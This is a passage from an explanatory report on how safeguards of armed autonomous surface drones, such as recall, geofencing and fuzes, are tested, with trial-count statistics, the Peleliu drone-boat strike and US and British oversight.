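The choice of which trials to count can change the measured success rate. In the earlier recall example, 30% of orders never reached the boat. If testers discard those trials because "the link was down", they will report a 98% success rate even though the recall often fails.

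For the geofence, testers need to track the boat with their own radar, because a boat with a false position will record that it stayed inside. They should also report the worst run. If 99 runs stop at the line and one goes 5 kilometres past it, the average overshoot is only 50 metres.

Test reports should list false aborts alongside the other figures, because a boat that cancels every attack would never hit a wrong target. Warheads have two failure rates: how often they fail to explode at the target, which is a military problem, and how often they stay live after a miss, which endangers whoever finds them. Testers can measure most of the second rate with an inert main charge.

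### What each kind of test can show

Simulation lets engineers run thousands of encounters, including ones too dangerous to stage. The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), considers it infeasible to test every combat scenario live. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) therefore supports simulation, provided that analysts compare the predictions with physical tests. Simulation also needs good models of the enemy, which are scarce. According to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that intelligence agencies had validated.

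In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the boat's real computer and radios to a simulation of the sea. This can expose timing faults and overloaded networks, like the one behind the Chancellorsville accident. It won't show what happens when a wave covers the antenna or salt jams the arming mechanism.

The best way to test safeguards is to insert faults deliberately, because most safeguards act only when something has gone wrong. Testers cut the link, freeze a sensor, supply a wrong position or remove the main power, then check the response. They should also combine faults, since one event can cause several. Ten faults make 45 pairs, and testing each pair in four mission phases takes 180 trials. Testers can run most of these on the simulator, then repeat the worst cases on a real boat with an inert warhead and a separate engine cut-off. The Department of Defense requires the intended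 user or a suitable agency to accredit such simulators and tools before officials base purchasing decisions on them.

Harbour trials add real handling and people. They can reveal a confusing mode switch or a rule that makes no sense under tow, as the 2025 accident at Port Hueneme did. Because the water is sheltered, engineers learn little about steering in waves.

Longer trials at sea fill that gap. The US Navy's large prototype USVs collected nearly 10,000 hours of autonomy data over more than 100,000 nautical miles, with crews aboard to intervene, according to Shephard Media. Higher seas caused problems for the software. Defense Daily's *Navy Unmanned Official Optimistic On USV Testing and Improvements To Fix Autonomy* reports that safety crews disabled the vessels 13 times during trials in the Pacific. The programme manager warned that human captains can be over-cautious, so some of those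 interventions may have been unnecessary.

Live exercises test the boat, warhead and crew together, but they are expensive, so they are rare. FlightGlobal reported that only one of the Navy's three test firings of its new anti-radar missile, the AARGM-ER, succeeded in fiscal 2025. With so few tests, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 1% to 91%. DOT&E reports that the Navy also still needs a mobile target for torpedo tests that accurately represents a diesel-electric submarine, and that it is considering using old submarines for some tests.

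### The attack on the former USS Peleliu

On 17 July 2026, during the RIMPAC exercise, the US Navy drove an explosive GARC into the decommissioned amphibious assault ship USS Peleliu. The warhead worked as designed and left a substantial hole at the waterline, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026).

Accounts of the attack differ on how many boats took part and how they were controlled. *U.S. Navy Deploys Ukraine-Style Kamikaze Sea Drones During Pacific SINKEX* (Naval News, 2026) describes two attacking boats and calls them "Navy-piloted". *Navy's GARC Kamikaze Drone Boat Blew A Hole In Ex-USS Peleliu* (The War Zone, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that two GARCs were present but only one attacked, using a full autonomy package, Anduril's Lattice. One attack is more likely, because The Maritime Executive reports that the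 second boat stayed to film later missile strikes. Both descriptions of the controls could be true, since a person can steer or supervise a boat that carries autonomy software. The degree of autonomy in the attack is therefore unknown.

The conditions were about as easy as a live attack can be. The ship was an abandoned hulk that other weapons had already damaged. According to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Partner Nations conduct SINKEX during RIMPAC 26* (2026), it lay more than 50 nautical miles off Kauai, and the Navy surveys the area for people, vessels and aircraft before any such exercise. None of these accounts mentions jamming, a recall order or a deliberate fault.

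A boat whose recall receiver had failed before launch could have produced the same video. A boat that attacks any large object ahead of it could have too, since there was nothing else to hit. The test shows that the boat can reach a hulk and that its warhead can blow a hole in one, but it provides no figure for any row of the table above.

Naval News describes RIMPAC as an operational test event, so it would have been a good occasion to test the safeguards. The Navy could have sent the second GARC towards the hulk without a warhead, recalled it at the last abort distance, and then repeated the run with the link cut. If the Navy did this, it hasn't published the results.

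### How many trials without a failure?

Suppose a safeguard fails with probability p in each trial. It works with probability 1 − p, so the chance that it works in all of n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim that the failure rate is below p with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

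n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a 10% failure rate, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.105 = 28.4, which rounds up to 29 trials.

| Failure rate to support | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The middle column is approximately 3 ÷ p. The 95% describes the test procedure, in that a safeguard with a true failure rate of 1% would pass 299 trials in a row less than 5% of the time.

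A safeguard that meets the permitted failure rate can also fail this test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Designers therefore have to aim for a failure rate well below the limit.

Recall trials are easy to repeat because the boat survives them. Ten boats that each run six trials a day would complete 299 trials in five days and 2,995 in 50. Warhead trials are much harder to repeat. If each one destroyed a boat, 2,995 trials would use up three years of Corsair production at the rate Saronic had reached by March 2026. Engineers therefore test fuzes separately from the boat.

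Each safeguard needs its own trials. The attack on the Peleliu tested once whether the system could carry out an attack, but did not test whether it could be recalled. Even for the attack, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%, at 95% confidence.

### When a clean record misleads

The formula is valid only if the trials resemble the missions. Suppose a navy completes 299 test recalls without a failure, all with a clear link. If one mission in five then meets jamming, and the jamming blocks half of the recalls on those missions, jamming alone produces a failure rate of 10%. M85 bomblets similarly failed far more often in Lebanon than in tests.

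DOT&E raised this problem with Knifefish, a US Navy UUV that hunts for mines. Defense Daily's *DOT&E Criticizes Knifefish Testing Environment As Too Limited* reports that the trials took place in areas similar to those where the developers had trained and tuned Knifefish's classification software, so DOT&E couldn't tell how well the vehicle would perform elsewhere.

Trials can also be too alike to count separately. Thirty runs on one calm afternoon share the same weather, the same crew and perhaps the same lucky radio conditions. A common correction is:

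effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of trials in each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. For 300 trials in ten daily groups of 30, with r = 0.1, the answer is about 77. A clean record then supports a failure rate below about 4%, not 1%.

Software changes are another problem, because earlier trials tested the old version. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had its unarmed ship USX-1 Defiant sail more than 2,000 nautical miles in the open ocean in 2025. After engineering changes over the winter, the ship went back to sea for acceptance trials of its improved navigation and machinery software, according to DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*. An armed boat also needs new trials after such changes. Engineers can keep some of the old evidence if they show that the change didn't affect the safeguard, but they can't drop a failed trial from the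 count because they have since fixed the fault.

Learning software makes safeguards harder to test. *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) points out that traditional assurance methods assume a system behaves repeatably. It recommends widening an autonomous vessel's operating limits gradually as evidence accumulates, within a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe for a stated use.

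Test results predict field performance least reliably when an enemy is trying to defeat the safeguards. Random trials measure how often a weakness appears by chance, but a weakness that appears in one trial in 1,000 could appear on every mission once an enemy learns to cause it. DOT&E says adversaries are developing weapons faster than testers can build validated models of them. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023) recommends periodic retesting against new threats and warns that attacks and defences often work differently at sea than in the laboratory.

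Simulation and earlier trials can still reduce the number of new trials needed. Suppose a navy has 1,000 clean simulated recalls, and analysts who have compared the simulator with sea trials decide that each counts as a tenth of a real one. The simulated recalls then count as 100 real trials, so 199 more clean recalls at sea would support a failure rate below 1%. The weighting is a judgement, so someone independent of the manufacturer should set it before the sea trials begin. A simulated failure is often more useful than a simulated success, because engineers can use it to decide what to look for on the boat.

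### Independent review in the United States and Britain

The US Army, Navy and Air Force each have a weapon safety board, and the three can jointly review a weapon the services share, according to the Department of Defense's *Preparation Guide for the Joint Services Weapon Safety Review Safety Data Package* (2014). *Lessons Learned with the Application of MIL-STD-882D* (Caro, 2005) describes the purpose of the Navy's board, the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, as independent and technical. A separate Navy team checks whether ships can store and move weapons safely. The team did this for a one-way attack aerial drone that later took off from a warship in December 2025, according to Seapower's *SWIT Prevents Costly Mistakes Before Weapons Reach the Fleet* (2026).

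DOT&E judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions, which is a broader job than the safety boards have. CBS News reported that, by law, no weapon system can go into full production without DOT&E's approval. A weapon can be safe to store and launch but still fail DOT&E's tests, so the safety boards and DOT&E can't replace each other.

In Britain, the Defence Ordnance, Munitions and Explosives Safety Regulator sets mandatory rules and can enforce them. The Ministry of Defence's *DSA 02.OME Defence Ordnance, Munitions and Explosives Regulations* (2026) contains these rules and calls for the people who deliver military output to be organisationally separate from those who set and enforce safety standards. The rules apply from the first concept through experiments and trials to disposal, so they cover prototype boats. Risks must be either broadly acceptable, or tolerable and "as low as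 reasonably practicable". This is stricter on paper than Directive 3000.09, which requires only "acceptable levels".

A British project that can't comply may ask for a temporary waiver. It has to explain why it can't comply, show how it will reduce the danger, and get the responsible commander or official to accept the risk. The regulator aims to answer within 28 days of receiving everything it needs. Granting a waiver doesn't mean the regulator has judged the weapon safe.

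A British safety panel also reviews the documentary evidence for each weapon, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Chapter 13 DSA 03.OME Part 1 (JSP 520)* (2019), guidance that newer codes are replacing. The reviewers can spot a missing trial or a weak argument, but they depend on others to run the trials.

### American testing capacity since 2025

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that he called some of its functions redundant and expected to save $300 million a year. The office was back up to 45 posts by January 2026. The Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that posts for naval warfare fell from 15 to 6, then rose to 8.

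The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, so the drop exaggerates the loss of scrutiny. Staff told GAO they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know well. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) lists electronic warfare as one of the gaps, which matters for weapons whose safeguards depend on radio links and satellite navigation.

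DOT&E also oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track purchasing route called the middle tier of acquisition. Staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. GAO found a risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings, but it did not confirm any cases.

The public now has less information too. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that DOT&E had removed all its public reports from its website by August 2026. The official reason was that adversaries could use AI to mine the reports for weaknesses. Two senior Democrats in Congress have demanded an explanation. The concern about adversaries is real, and a detailed account of how a jammer defeats a recall should stay secret. But a count of successful recalls would reveal much less, and outsiders need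 something like it to judge a navy's claims.

### Faster fielding or more proof?

Hegseth has defended fast acquisition by saying that the Pentagon means to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". He has a point in wartime. If an attack boat arrives a year late, a navy may have to send sailors in its place. A year of trials against old jammers may also reveal little about the new ones, and combat provides evidence that no test range can.

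Putting an autonomous boat into service early benefits the sailors who can stay at home, but it shifts some of the risk to people who gain nothing from it, such as the crew of a passing ferry. Mass production also puts the same software fault into hundreds of boats at once.

The amount of testing needed depends heavily on the mission. The first section used invented odds of 1 in 1,000 that a stray armed boat would hit another vessel in empty ocean, and 1 in 10 in a busy strait. Suppose a navy accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an accident each time it has to recall a boat, and that every failed recall leaves a stray armed boat. The recall can then fail at most 10% of the time in empty ocean, which takes 29 trials without a failure to support, and at most 0.1% of the time in the strait, which takes 2,995.

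A navy that needs a new boat quickly could send it into empty water after a few weeks of trials, but keep it out of crowded straits until there is far stronger evidence that its safeguards work. Crews can practise recalls while the factory is still building boats, so much of the testing need not cause delay, and urgency seems a poor reason to skip 29 of the recalls.

### Records from real missions

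Once the boats are in service, every mission can add to the evidence if someone keeps records. Analysts need the software version, the mission file, the time of each command and its acknowledgement, every loss of contact, the position from each navigation source, all mode changes, the state of the warhead, and the images behind each identification. They also need the total number of missions and attempted recalls, including the uneventful ones, because they can't calculate a failure rate from failures alone.

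Inside Defense reported that the US Navy failed to collect "substantial" amounts of performance data on an uncrewed minesweeping system because of problems during testing. Collecting data from a one-way attack vessel is even harder, because the vessel destroys its own records when it hits its target. It has to send the most important data back before impact, and the control station should keep its own log in case jamming blocks the transmission.

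Near misses deserve the same attention as accidents. They include a recall that worked on the third attempt, a boat that used up most of its geofence buffer, and an operator who overruled the classifier just in time. The Ministry of Defence's *DSA 03 JSP 520 Chapter 08* (2019) counts near misses and defects in service as part of risk management.

Near misses also reveal a change sooner because there are more of them. Suppose a fleet normally has one accident and 20 near misses a year, and both double after a software update. If the update had changed nothing, two or more accidents would still occur in about 26% of years, so the second accident is weak evidence of a change. Forty or more near misses would occur in fewer than one year in 10,000.

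Near-miss reporting works only if crews report honestly. A fall in reported near misses may mean that the boats have become safer, or that crews are reporting less because an officer got into trouble for the last report. Analysts can check by comparing the reports with the automatic logs. They should also have the authority to restrict the boats' missions without waiting for an accident.
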